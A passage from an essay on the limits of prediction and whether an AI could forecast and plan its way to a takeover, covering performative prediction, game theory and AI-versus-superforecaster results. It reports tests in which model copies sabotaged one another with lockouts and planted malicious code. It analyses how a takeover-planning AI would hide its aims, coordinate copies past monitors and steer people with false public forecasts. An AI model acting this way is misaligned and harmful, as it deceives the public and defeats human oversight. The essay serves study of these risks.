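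Identical copies also don't always cooperate, although Davidson expects delegating work to a machine to avoid the conflicts of interest between an employer and an employee. In another of Anthropic's tests, three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, without being told about the others. They took one another for saboteurs, and some locked their rivals out or planted malicious code disguised as a rival's work. Newer models handled this better, and 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. A careful planner would avoid giving the contradictory instructions that caused this conflict. But copies in different places will see different things, and may disagree about what the plan requires.

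### Secrets and practice

A government can survey farmers about how much wheat they have, but an AI planning a takeover can't openly ask army officers whether they would support it, because each question could expose the plan. It would have to ask under some pretext or infer the answer from what it could observe. Large purchases can also give a plan away, since stockpiling tin drives up its price and other traders may try to find out why.

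A widely used AI might not need to ask for local knowledge, because people already tell it a great deal about their work, colleagues and worries in ordinary conversations. But each copy usually sees only its own conversations. To combine them, the AI would need access to the company's records or a hidden channel between copies, and either could be discovered. In Martin's experiment, the copies had no internet access, an automatic check examined every command before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed everything the team did. A secret network of copies would have to coordinate about as well as that team while avoiding similar controls.

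Skills learned by practice may hold an AI back for longer. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using written instructions alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built the laser. Factories depend on similar skills, such as recognizing from a machine's sound that it needs attention. Armies leave many decisions to officers in the field partly because those officers have experience that headquarters lacks.

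Robots could weaken this obstacle. Once a robot has learned a skill, its software can be copied to a million others, even if nobody can put the skill into words. Humans have to train each new worker separately. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 made substantial progress on tests of robotics, though designing a device or controlling a robot in a test is still far from running a chip factory. The first robot also still has to learn the skill. Simulation can replace some of the practice, but a particular factory has quirks that people discover only by working there, and an AI studying a chemical process that takes a week still has to wait a week for the result.

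Until robots can do this work, an AI could employ people who already know how. It could use their skills without learning them, but it would depend on workers who could stop cooperating if they found out what they were working for.

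## What happens when a prediction changes what it predicts?

People who learn what someone predicts they will do may behave differently as a result. This effect of a prediction on the behaviour it predicts is called reflexivity. It would remain a problem even for a forecaster with perfect measurements, unlimited computing power and complete local knowledge.

The standard example comes from the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which imagines a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors line up to withdraw their savings, and within two days it has failed. The rumour was false when it started, and people made it true by believing it. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit.

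Other forecasts are self-defeating. If a traffic service reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong.

Morgenstern illustrated the problem with a chase from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent, and his enemy Moriarty is following him. Holmes can stay on until Dover or get off at Canterbury. If Moriarty expects him at Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. If Moriarty expects that, Holmes should stay on, and so on without end. Thinking harder doesn't settle the question, because each man can work out what the other has concluded and act on it.

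### Forecasts that survive publication

Two papers from 1954 showed that Morgenstern had been too pessimistic. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied elections. They asked whether a forecaster who allowed for the public's reaction could publish a forecast that would still come true.

Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast that a candidate will win a share p of the vote, and some voters like to back a winner, so the actual share is 0.4 + 0.3p. A forecast of 50% produces a result of 55%, so it is wrong. The forecast comes true only if

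p = 0.4 + 0.3p, which gives p = 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.571

A forecast of 57.1% therefore produces a result of 57.1%. Mathematicians call this a fixed point.

At least one fixed point exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. The result can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so as the forecast rises smoothly from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point.

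This also works when people react against the forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a formula for an election in which a candidate's supporters stay at home if victory looks certain. If the candidate has a 90% chance of winning without a published forecast, publishing "90%" cuts the chance to about 64%. But the pollster can still publish an accurate forecast, because publishing "78%" produces a chance of about 78%.

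If the reaction to a forecast jumps, there may be no fixed point. Suppose a candidate gets 45% of the vote after any forecast above 50%, because supporters relax, and 55% after any other forecast. Every forecast is then wrong. Such jumps occur when people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. In Wisconsin, students just below the threshold were much more likely to graduate than those just above it.

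There can also be several fixed points. In Merton's bank, let p be the published forecast of the share of depositors who will withdraw their money, and suppose the share who actually do is 3p² − 2p³. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would each come true. A forecaster who prefers one of these outcomes can choose it and still have a perfect record.

### What the forecaster has to know

The 1954 result shows that a correct public forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster needs to know how people will react, including how many will believe the forecast. In the vote example, a pollster who wrongly thought the reaction was 0.4 + 0.2p would publish a forecast of 50%, and the actual vote would be 55%.

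*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) studies forecasts that a policymaker acts on. If the forecaster knows exactly how the policymaker will respond, the best forecast allows for the response in full and has no bias. But when the response is uncertain, the best forecast is generally biased, meaning wrong on average, because some bias can be worth accepting to make the errors less variable.

Economies can be even harder to predict. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

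It is also unclear how strongly forecasts affect people in general. The survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* found that voters moved towards parties that were gaining in the polls, but found no sign that they moved towards parties that were falling behind out of sympathy. Research on other kinds of expectations, such as teachers' expectations of their pupils, mostly finds small or moderate effects. A forecaster can often ignore a small effect, but it can still decide a close election.

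### Models that learn from their own effects

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. In one of their examples, a bank predicts which borrowers will default and charges the risky ones a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. When the bank retrains its model on the new data, the model is partly learning from the effects of its own earlier predictions.

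They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from using it. Training it again would give the same model back. Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable point depends on three quantities:

- ε, how much the data can change when the model changes
- β, how much a change in the data can alter the direction in which training moves the model
- γ, how sharply the model's error curves upward around its best setting

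Retraining is sure to converge if the measure of error is smooth enough and εβ/γ is less than 1. Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the vote example the ratio is 0.3. A pollster who starts with a forecast of 50% and then publishes each result as the next forecast gets 55%, 56.5% and 56.95%, and soon settles near 57.1%. If voters instead reacted against the forecast so strongly that the result was 1.1 − 1.2p, the fixed point would be 50%, but a pollster who started at 55% would get 44%, then 57.2%, then 41.4%, moving further away each time.

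Above the threshold, stable points can also be hard to compute. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once the ratio is even slightly above 1, finding a stable point is in general as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem with no known fast method. This is a worst-case result for models with many parameters, and a pollster with one number to choose can just solve the equation.

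Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. However people react, some mixture of these models is stable, and standard learning methods can find it. In the election where every forecast failed, the pollster could toss a coin to choose between publishing 50% and 51%. Publishing 50% would lead to a result of 55%, and publishing 51% would lead to 45%. The forecasts would be about right on average, though each would be wrong by five or six points.

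*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows more generally that a forecaster can always find predictions that match the outcomes on average, but these predictions can be useless. Suppose an event happens half the time if the forecast is 50%, but always happens if the forecast is 100%. Someone who always forecasts 50% is perfectly calibrated but tells people nothing, even though forecasting 100% would be right every time.

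Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers a way to cope with predictions that strongly influence outcomes when part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. Suppose a video site predicts that people will watch a video for time f, and they actually watch for s + 2f, where s depends on the video's quality and 2f comes from the site promoting videos with high predictions. Ordinary retraining would push the predictions up without limit. If training includes a large enough penalty on high predictions, the predictions settle at a fixed fraction of s, so the site still ranks the videos by quality.

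The predicted times can be far too low, though. With a penalty of 4 in Hardt's formula, the prediction settles at s/3 while people watch for 5s/3, five times as long. Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the model's influence, provided that influence stays the same between rounds. That partly answers Palacio-Vera's objection, since a forecaster can learn by experiment how people react to a forecast. A company with millions of users can run such experiments every day, but someone planning a coup can't stage several trial coups to learn how the army reacts.

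### Steering instead of learning

Once predictions affect outcomes, a forecaster can reduce its errors by making the world easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between a stable prediction and the one with the lowest error, using a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2θ when the model predicts 0.5 + θ. The stable prediction is 75%, because heads then comes up 75% of the time. Predicting 83% instead lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. Heads then comes up only about 77% of the time, so the prediction is too high, but the coin has become more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

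The gain is small in this example, but manipulation can occur without anyone intending it. Training that rewards accuracy measured after the model has influenced the outcome would favour the exaggerated prediction. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* looks for ways to reward forecasters without encouraging them to manipulate the world.

### Opponents who adapt

Voters and borrowers react to a forecast, but they usually aren't trying to make it fail, whereas an opponent often is. Unlike a storm, which doesn't change course because someone has prepared for it, a general who learns where the enemy expects an attack may attack somewhere else.

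Matching pennies is the simplest game of this kind. Two players each choose heads or tails in secret. The first player wins $1 from the second if the coins match and loses $1 if they don't. The first player's winnings are:

| | Second player: heads | Second player: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: heads** | +$1 | −$1 |
| **First player: tails** | −$1 | +$1 |

Suppose the second player tosses a fair coin and keeps it hidden. The first player then wins half the time whether they choose heads or tails, so every strategy earns nothing on average, even for a superintelligence. But if the second player chooses heads 60% of the time, a first player who notices can always choose heads and gain an average of 20 cents a round.

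Randomising stops an opponent from outguessing a player, but it doesn't always put the player in a good position. In their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the best strategies for Holmes and Moriarty, using assumed values for capture and escape. Holmes should get off at Canterbury with 60% probability, and Moriarty should go to Dover with 60% probability. Moriarty then catches Holmes 48% of the time, even though he can't outguess him.

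Randomising also helps only if the player has more than one reasonable option. A chess player who chooses moves at random is unpredictable but loses quickly. A table of payoffs lists only the options that somebody has thought of. If an AI finds one that its opponents have missed, such as a way to stop the train between stations, their randomising may not protect them.

A public forecast can succeed even when people respond to it strategically. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster study a model in which all players act on the same calibrated public forecast. The forecasts are often close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so no player has a reason to depart from them.

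### How well people randomise

People often fail to randomise without help. ScienceAlert's *Scientists Reveal a Clever Trick to Help Win Rock Paper Scissors* reports on a study in which pairs of people played about 15,000 rounds in all, 480 per pair. Most players chose one option too often, usually rock, and they switched options more often than chance would predict. The University of Sussex's *Rock, Paper, Scissors* describes another experiment, in which players became more predictable after any loss or a big win.

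The advantage from exploiting even a modest bias adds up over many rounds. If someone chose rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, an opponent who always chose paper would win 40% of rounds and lose 30%. After 480 rounds, the opponent would be 48 wins ahead on average. But the advantage in a single round would be slight, and a struggle for power may depend on a few decisions that nobody can repeat.

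People can also be less predictable than these experiments suggest. In some competitive games, researchers have found human choices about as random as a computer's. Someone who knows that a clever opponent is watching can be more random still by using dice to choose a patrol route or decide which accounts to audit. This is harder when the opponent has years of records and the victim doesn't realise they are in a contest.

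### Discoveries nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper called the effect of a prediction on events the "Oedipus effect", as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) notes, but his main argument that history is unpredictable, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), doesn't depend on it. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow, since anyone who knew it would already have discovered it. So nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge.

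Popper applied this to machines too, arguing that no calculating machine could predict its own future results by scientific methods. An AI that makes discoveries can't completely escape this argument, because it can't state a future discovery without already having made it.

But a planner often needs to know only roughly what a discovery will do. In 1943 the American atomic bomb project was planning around a weapon that nobody had built. Its scientists didn't know which design would work, so they pursued more than one. They could still prepare factories and aircraft because they knew what the bomb was meant to do.

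An AI that keeps its discoveries secret would know things about the near future that its opponents don't, just as the American government could plan for the atomic bomb and Japan's leaders could not. Popper's argument would still apply to discoveries the AI hasn't made yet, and to those of rival laboratories. When research is fast, this limits how far ahead anyone can plan, but whoever is making most of the discoveries has an advantage.

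### How an edge disappears

In financial markets, a forecaster can lose an advantage by using it. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a bill becomes law and costs 40 cents, and an AI correctly estimates the chance at 55%. The AI buys contracts, which pushes the price up. Once the price reaches 55 cents, the AI can expect no profit from buying more, and anyone can read its estimate from the price.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) describes blogger Scott Alexander's meeting with the founder of a company whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on future events. Growing by the same factor again would have turned the $2 million into more than $100 billion. The founder didn't expect to repeat the gain, because the AI had already taken the easy money and other people's AIs were now competing for what was left.

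Much of the AI's advantage probably came from speed. Alexander explains that plenty of people can beat these markets, but they need hours to find each opportunity and can bet only a few thousand dollars on it before the price corrects. An AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. The profits are therefore weak evidence that it saw further ahead than the best human forecasters.

The example partly supports critics of takeover scenarios, since a large advantage shrank within months as prices adjusted and rivals copied it. But the founder kept the $2 million, and an AI could likewise keep any computers it bought or political influence it gained through a temporary advantage.

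### Secret forecasts and self-fulfilling ones

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which don't affect other people because nobody else knows about them. An AI that secretly predicts a bank failure doesn't have to find a fixed point. But acting on the prediction can reveal it, just as stockpiling tin can reveal a plan. The AI can hide its prediction for longer by acting on a small scale, but it then gains less each time.

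Forecasters can use public forecasts to influence people. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. Among trackers, a forecast that everyone believes can come true because they believe it. A forecaster who knew exactly how many people would believe a public forecast could publish a false one while privately predicting the real outcome.

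Merton's essay also describes two nations that come to believe war between them is inevitable. Each builds up weapons in response to the other, and their preparations help bring about the war they expected. An AI that both governments trusted could start such a spiral with a forecast, or help stop one by giving each side good reason to think the other wanted peace.

This kind of influence depends on people believing the forecaster. Alexander expects people to accept a precise probability more readily from an AI than from a person, but he also observes that they keep repeating false claims they could correct by briefly asking an AI. A single AI that most people consulted would have more influence than one of many AIs that disagreed with each other. Institutions can also reduce people's reasons to act on a forecast. If deposits are insured, a prediction that everyone else will withdraw gives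 depositors much less reason to join the queue, because they have little to lose by leaving their money in the bank.

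## How close are the best forecasters to the limit in human affairs?

Researchers can estimate the limit on weather forecasts by running a physical model from almost identical starting states. Nobody has such a model for elections, wars or careers. Researchers have to look for a limit there by scoring many forecasts, checking whether better methods still reduce the error, and judging how much of the remaining error is due to chance. By December 2026 the best AI systems could forecast world events about as well as the best people. It is still unclear whether both are close to the limit.

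### The Brier score and its floor

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Even a perfect forecaster can't expect a score of zero. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.3, meaning that no available information or reasoning could improve on that estimate. A forecaster who says 0.3 scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, and so expects

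0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21

A forecaster who says 0.4 expects 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.22. In general, if the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible error, which no forecaster can avoid. The term (q − p)² is the forecaster's own error. Because the difference is squared, being wrong by ten percentage points adds only 0.01.

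Nobody can observe an event's probability, p, because the event either happens or doesn't. A perfect forecaster could score 0.21 on very uncertain questions, and a poor forecaster could get the same score on easy ones. Comparing two forecasters on the same questions shows which is probably closer to the best achievable score, but not how far either is from it.

Luck can easily hide a small difference. In the example, the worse forecaster, who says 0.4, does better by 0.13 when the event happens and worse by 0.07 when it doesn't. After 16 independent questions of this kind, that forecaster would be ahead about a third of the time. It would take about 340 questions for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for treating a difference as real.

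Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's forecasters with a prediction market on 16 US Senate races in November 2026. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and the market 0.101 (lower is better), assuming that Mary Peltola won in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. If she lost, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. The superforecasters led either way, but that one race could change both scores by more than the initial 0.015 gap between them.

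The floor also depends on what a forecaster can find out. A newspaper reader may put the chance of an attack next week at 30%, while the general who ordered the attack knows the chance is close to 100%. Tournaments mostly measure how well people use public information, so they can't show the limit for an AI that reads private messages.

### Evidence for a low ceiling

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock spent about two decades collecting some 28,000 predictions from 284 experts. Their accuracy was only slightly better than chance, and simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, did better. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the experts' predictions became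 less accurate the further ahead they looked, approaching chance at five years, and attributed this to the butterfly effect.

Some people could forecast better than the experts' poor results suggested. Tetlock's team later identified the first superforecasters in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Superforecasters predicting events 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants predicting 100 days ahead.

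Accuracy also declines faster for some subjects than for others. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Nuclear programmes take years and require visible factories, which may help explain the difference.

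Individual lives have proved hard to predict even with a lot of data. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict how 15-year-olds and their families were doing. They had almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The organisers gave them the outcomes for half of the families and tested their predictions on other families.

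On a scale where 0 is no better than predicting the average and 1 is perfect, the best teams scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and the loss of a parent's job. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, which suggests they had found most of what could be learned from those data. But about 2,100 families is a small training set for so many variables, and surveys leave out much of a person's life, so the challenge is stronger evidence about the limits of such surveys than about the limits of prediction.

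In *Prediction Without Markets* (2010), Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues tested how much prediction markets improve on simple models. Their model of sports results used home advantage and each team's win-loss record. Their model of box office takings used the number of screens and the volume of Google searches. The markets' typical error was only about 3% lower than the models' for sports and 6% lower for films.

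Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that these percentages make the markets look worse than they were. Sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because predictable games would lose viewers. The market improved on the simple model by half as much as knowing the two teams' records improved the forecast. Goel and his co-authors had anticipated part of this objection by looking separately at games between a winning team and a losing one. The market's advantage was still small, with an error of 13.0 points against the simple model's 13.5.

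Alexander's better argument is that geopolitics differs from sport. Sports markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by about 0.04 on the Brier scale, while professional forecasters on the website Metaculus, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, beat it by 0.13. Football is therefore a poor guide to how predictable world events are. However, the figures don't show how much the professionals could still improve, because many geopolitical questions are easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

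### A prediction about AI forecasters

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at geopolitical forecasting. AI merely matching humans would be consistent with this prediction. To refute it, AI would have to beat trained people by a meaningful margin, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't specify how large that is.

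The prediction also covers people with simple automated tools, and tools can make forecasts much more accurate. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, cites a study of 991 people whose accuracy rose by 24–28% when they had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, an AI model from 2023. People with stronger assistants may do even better, but their success would be weaker evidence of how well humans forecast.

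### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't remember the answers. Half the questions concern data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The Metaculus synthesis casts doubt on several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters, because those claims relied on questions about past events.

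Superforecasters were still ahead in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081. The best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably matched the accuracy of superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. The institute's test comparing it with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that chance alone would often produce a gap that large. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15. These tests did not detect a difference in accuracy, but they do not show that there is none.

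In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment disputes the comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update them. The institute extrapolates from those results to compare superforecasters with AI systems answering newer questions. Good Judgment says that discussion and updating are essential to how superforecasters work, and that teams do better than individuals in controlled trials. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is sound. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was also specifically about teams.

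The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Good Judgment warned that repeating the old design would not fix the main problem.

### Copying the market

Good Judgment also points out that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for many questions. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, so it may have mostly copied them.

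*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 423,396 forecasts to measure how much the forecasters added to the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did demonstrably better after correction for the number of tests.

That comparison is slightly unfair, because the scoring uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, while forecasters saw a price from ten days earlier. But about three quarters of the entries on the published leaderboard did no better than someone who repeated the older price.

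ForecastBench also tested its own basic models with and without the market price. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models couldn't search the news, so their low scores are weak evidence about systems that can.

The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest to beating the market. The superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, had a Brier score of 0.083 on 57 questions, compared with 0.100 for the market. Dominus gives a p-value of 0.017 for this difference. If the difference is real, the market price was not at the floor, and an AI that mostly copies prices may stop improving before it reaches the floor.

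Good Judgment reports that the *Financial Times* tested an AI system on past Federal Reserve interest rate decisions and found that it only matched the market, on which it relied heavily. Superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a rate cut in September 2025, when the market was in the low 90s, and the cut happened. But that success by itself is very weak evidence that they forecast better than the market, because a forecast of 92% would have scored only 0.0064 worse.

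### From 20 points behind to almost level

Metaculus compares AI with people more often. In its FutureEval tournaments, ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasting bots answer the same questions. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. In spring 2026 the two teams shared 99 questions on subjects such as politics, technology and health.

Metaculus combines each team's forecasts and scores them by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. The averages per question, from Metaculus's spring analysis and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, are:

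| Season | Bots' score relative to professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, a gap of 20 points means that if the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, the bots gave it about 49%. With a gap of 0.26 points, the bots would have given it about 59.8%.

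The spring result was precise enough to show that the bots had improved a great deal. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4.87 points behind the professionals to 2.37 points ahead. The change in summer was too small to show whether the bots were still improving or had levelled off.

The professionals looked stronger in some other comparisons. They did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots won many of the others by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. In summer, adding weak bots to a strong team made it worse, and a team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points below the professionals.

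In the Metaculus Cup, bots compete directly with anyone who enters. Humans took the top two places in the spring 2026 Cup and a bot came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. In July, Astral Codex Ten found that only two of the humans from the spring top ten were in the summer top ten.

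### Plateau or continued gains?

According to Alexander, AI forecasters will level off at or slightly above the human level if people are already close to the limit. Otherwise they will keep improving until they are far better than the best people. Reeves thinks a plateau is more likely, partly because of the study of prediction markets, while Alexander puts the chance of continued gains at about 70%.

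De Neufville suggests that AI could make forecasts more accurate because people often rely on judgement when a full analysis would take too long, while an AI can do a week of a person's research in half an hour. He works with the forecasting company Preseen, whose AI read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. AI forecasters also still make avoidable mistakes. They fail to read some web pages, miss connections and are sometimes overconfident. Correcting these faults should make them more accurate, unless other errors take their place.

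Alexander tried to estimate how much AI could improve on the best human forecasters. He used a scale where professional forecasters score 35 and a perfect forecaster scores 100, and considered what would happen if AI's improvement were as large as some past advance. To show what each score would mean, he estimated the average probability that the AI would give to the correct answer on a question where the market gives 50%.

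| Assumed size of the gain | AI's score | Probability given to the correct answer | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets' gain over simple models | 56 | 54% | 0.23 |
| The elite team Samotsvety's gain over other superforecasters | 65 | 56% | 0.22 |
| Computers' lead over the best humans at chess | 85 | 62% | 0.19 |

The Brier scores follow from the probabilities if the AI is well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 60% chance happen 60% of the time. When such an AI gives an event probability q, the average probability it assigns to the correct answer is q² + (1 − q)², or 1 − 2q(1 − q), and its expected Brier score is q(1 − q). An average probability of 54% on the correct answer therefore corresponds to a Brier score of 0.23, compared with the market's 0.25.

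These figures are rough guesses, as Alexander acknowledges, and none comes from measuring how predictable world events are. The comparison with chess is especially doubtful, because chess players can see the whole board and know all the rules. The estimates do suggest that even large gains in skill might look modest on an uncertain question. Such an advantage, like exploiting a bias in rock paper scissors, would help mainly over many bets.

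The best forecasters could also improve more on some questions than on others. Alexander suggests that whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 might be almost fully predictable to someone who understood AI and economics well enough. This is hard to test, and it assumes that governments' choices over those decades depend on things such a person could know.

In July, Alexander expected another year or two of results to show which scenario was right. A clear and lasting lead for AI would refute the idea that humans are near the limit. A plateau would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that the remaining error was irreducible, that AI was copying human forecasts, or that everyone was using the same public information.

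### Longer horizons and harder questions

Most of these tournaments cover events weeks or months away, because longer-range forecasts take years to score. FutureEval's spring questions, for example, all had answers by May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute began a longer test in 2022, when it asked 169 people about threats to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Today's AI forecasters are too new to have a comparable record.

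Tournament questions also need clear answers, which can make them less useful. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity", which depended on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95% chance that AI would meet this standard by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor think passing such exams is weak evidence that AI can replace professional workers.

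Planners need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if a particular event occurs. About a year before Alexander (2026) wrote *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts told Alexander that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and that they expected it to improve gradually.

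Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose a bad economy helps the Democrats win an election and then continues for another year. A forecaster could correctly say that a bad economy next year is more likely if the Democrats win, even if their victory does the economy no harm. To choose between actions, a planner needs to know what each action would cause.

An AI could try to separate cause from coincidence by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, far too many for most human teams but manageable for an AI. At least one company already tries something similar, but nobody has measured how well it works. Researchers can't rerun an election with a different winner, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv, in which they can return to a saved position, change one thing and see what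 happens. Even if the method works in the game, it may not work in real politics, where people have more options than the game allows.

Progress in AI has been unusually hard to predict. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI.

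One such miss proves little, since events with a true chance of 5% should happen one time in twenty. But Alexander reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts still doubt that forecasters have a special problem with AI. One unexpected advance can make many related forecasts wrong at once, so a long list of misses may contain fewer independent errors than it seems. Forecasters may also have missed partly because they lacked information. Someone inside an AI company who could see its unreleased results might have given a much higher chance than 5%.

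## Does intelligence help less with long-term strategy?

Questions in forecasting tournaments are mostly about events weeks or months away, but a plan to take over the world could take years. Barak and Edelman argue that extra intelligence helps less over such long periods. They expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but to have a much smaller advantage in leading a company or a country.

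### Humans would have AI too

People facing a hostile AI would have AI systems of their own. Barak and Edelman therefore divide AIs by the kind of goal they pursue. A short-term goal has a result that people can judge on its merits, such as a working program or a design for a bridge. A long-term goal, such as raising a country's income over a generation, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. They imagine a contest between an AI with long-term goals and humans who use AIs with short-term goals. Their example is two rival companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI.

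The humans lose only if powerful AIs with long-term goals exist and are far more useful than short-term ones in several important fields. Barak and Edelman doubt that they would be so much more useful, mainly because they think skill helps most over intermediate time horizons. Beyond some point, even a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

Suppose two people forecast a chaotic system. One starts with an error of 0.1% of the largest possible error and the other with 1%, and both errors double every day until they reach 100%. After one day both forecasts are good, with errors of 0.2% and 2%. After seven days the better forecaster's error is 13%, while the other's has reached 100%. After ten days both errors are 100%, so the better forecaster no longer has an advantage.

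But for about three days in this example, only one of the two can predict anything. A commenter on the essay made the same point about war, where predicting the weather one day further ahead than the enemy could matter a great deal. The argument also depends on how far ahead useful predictions are possible in politics and business, which nobody has measured.

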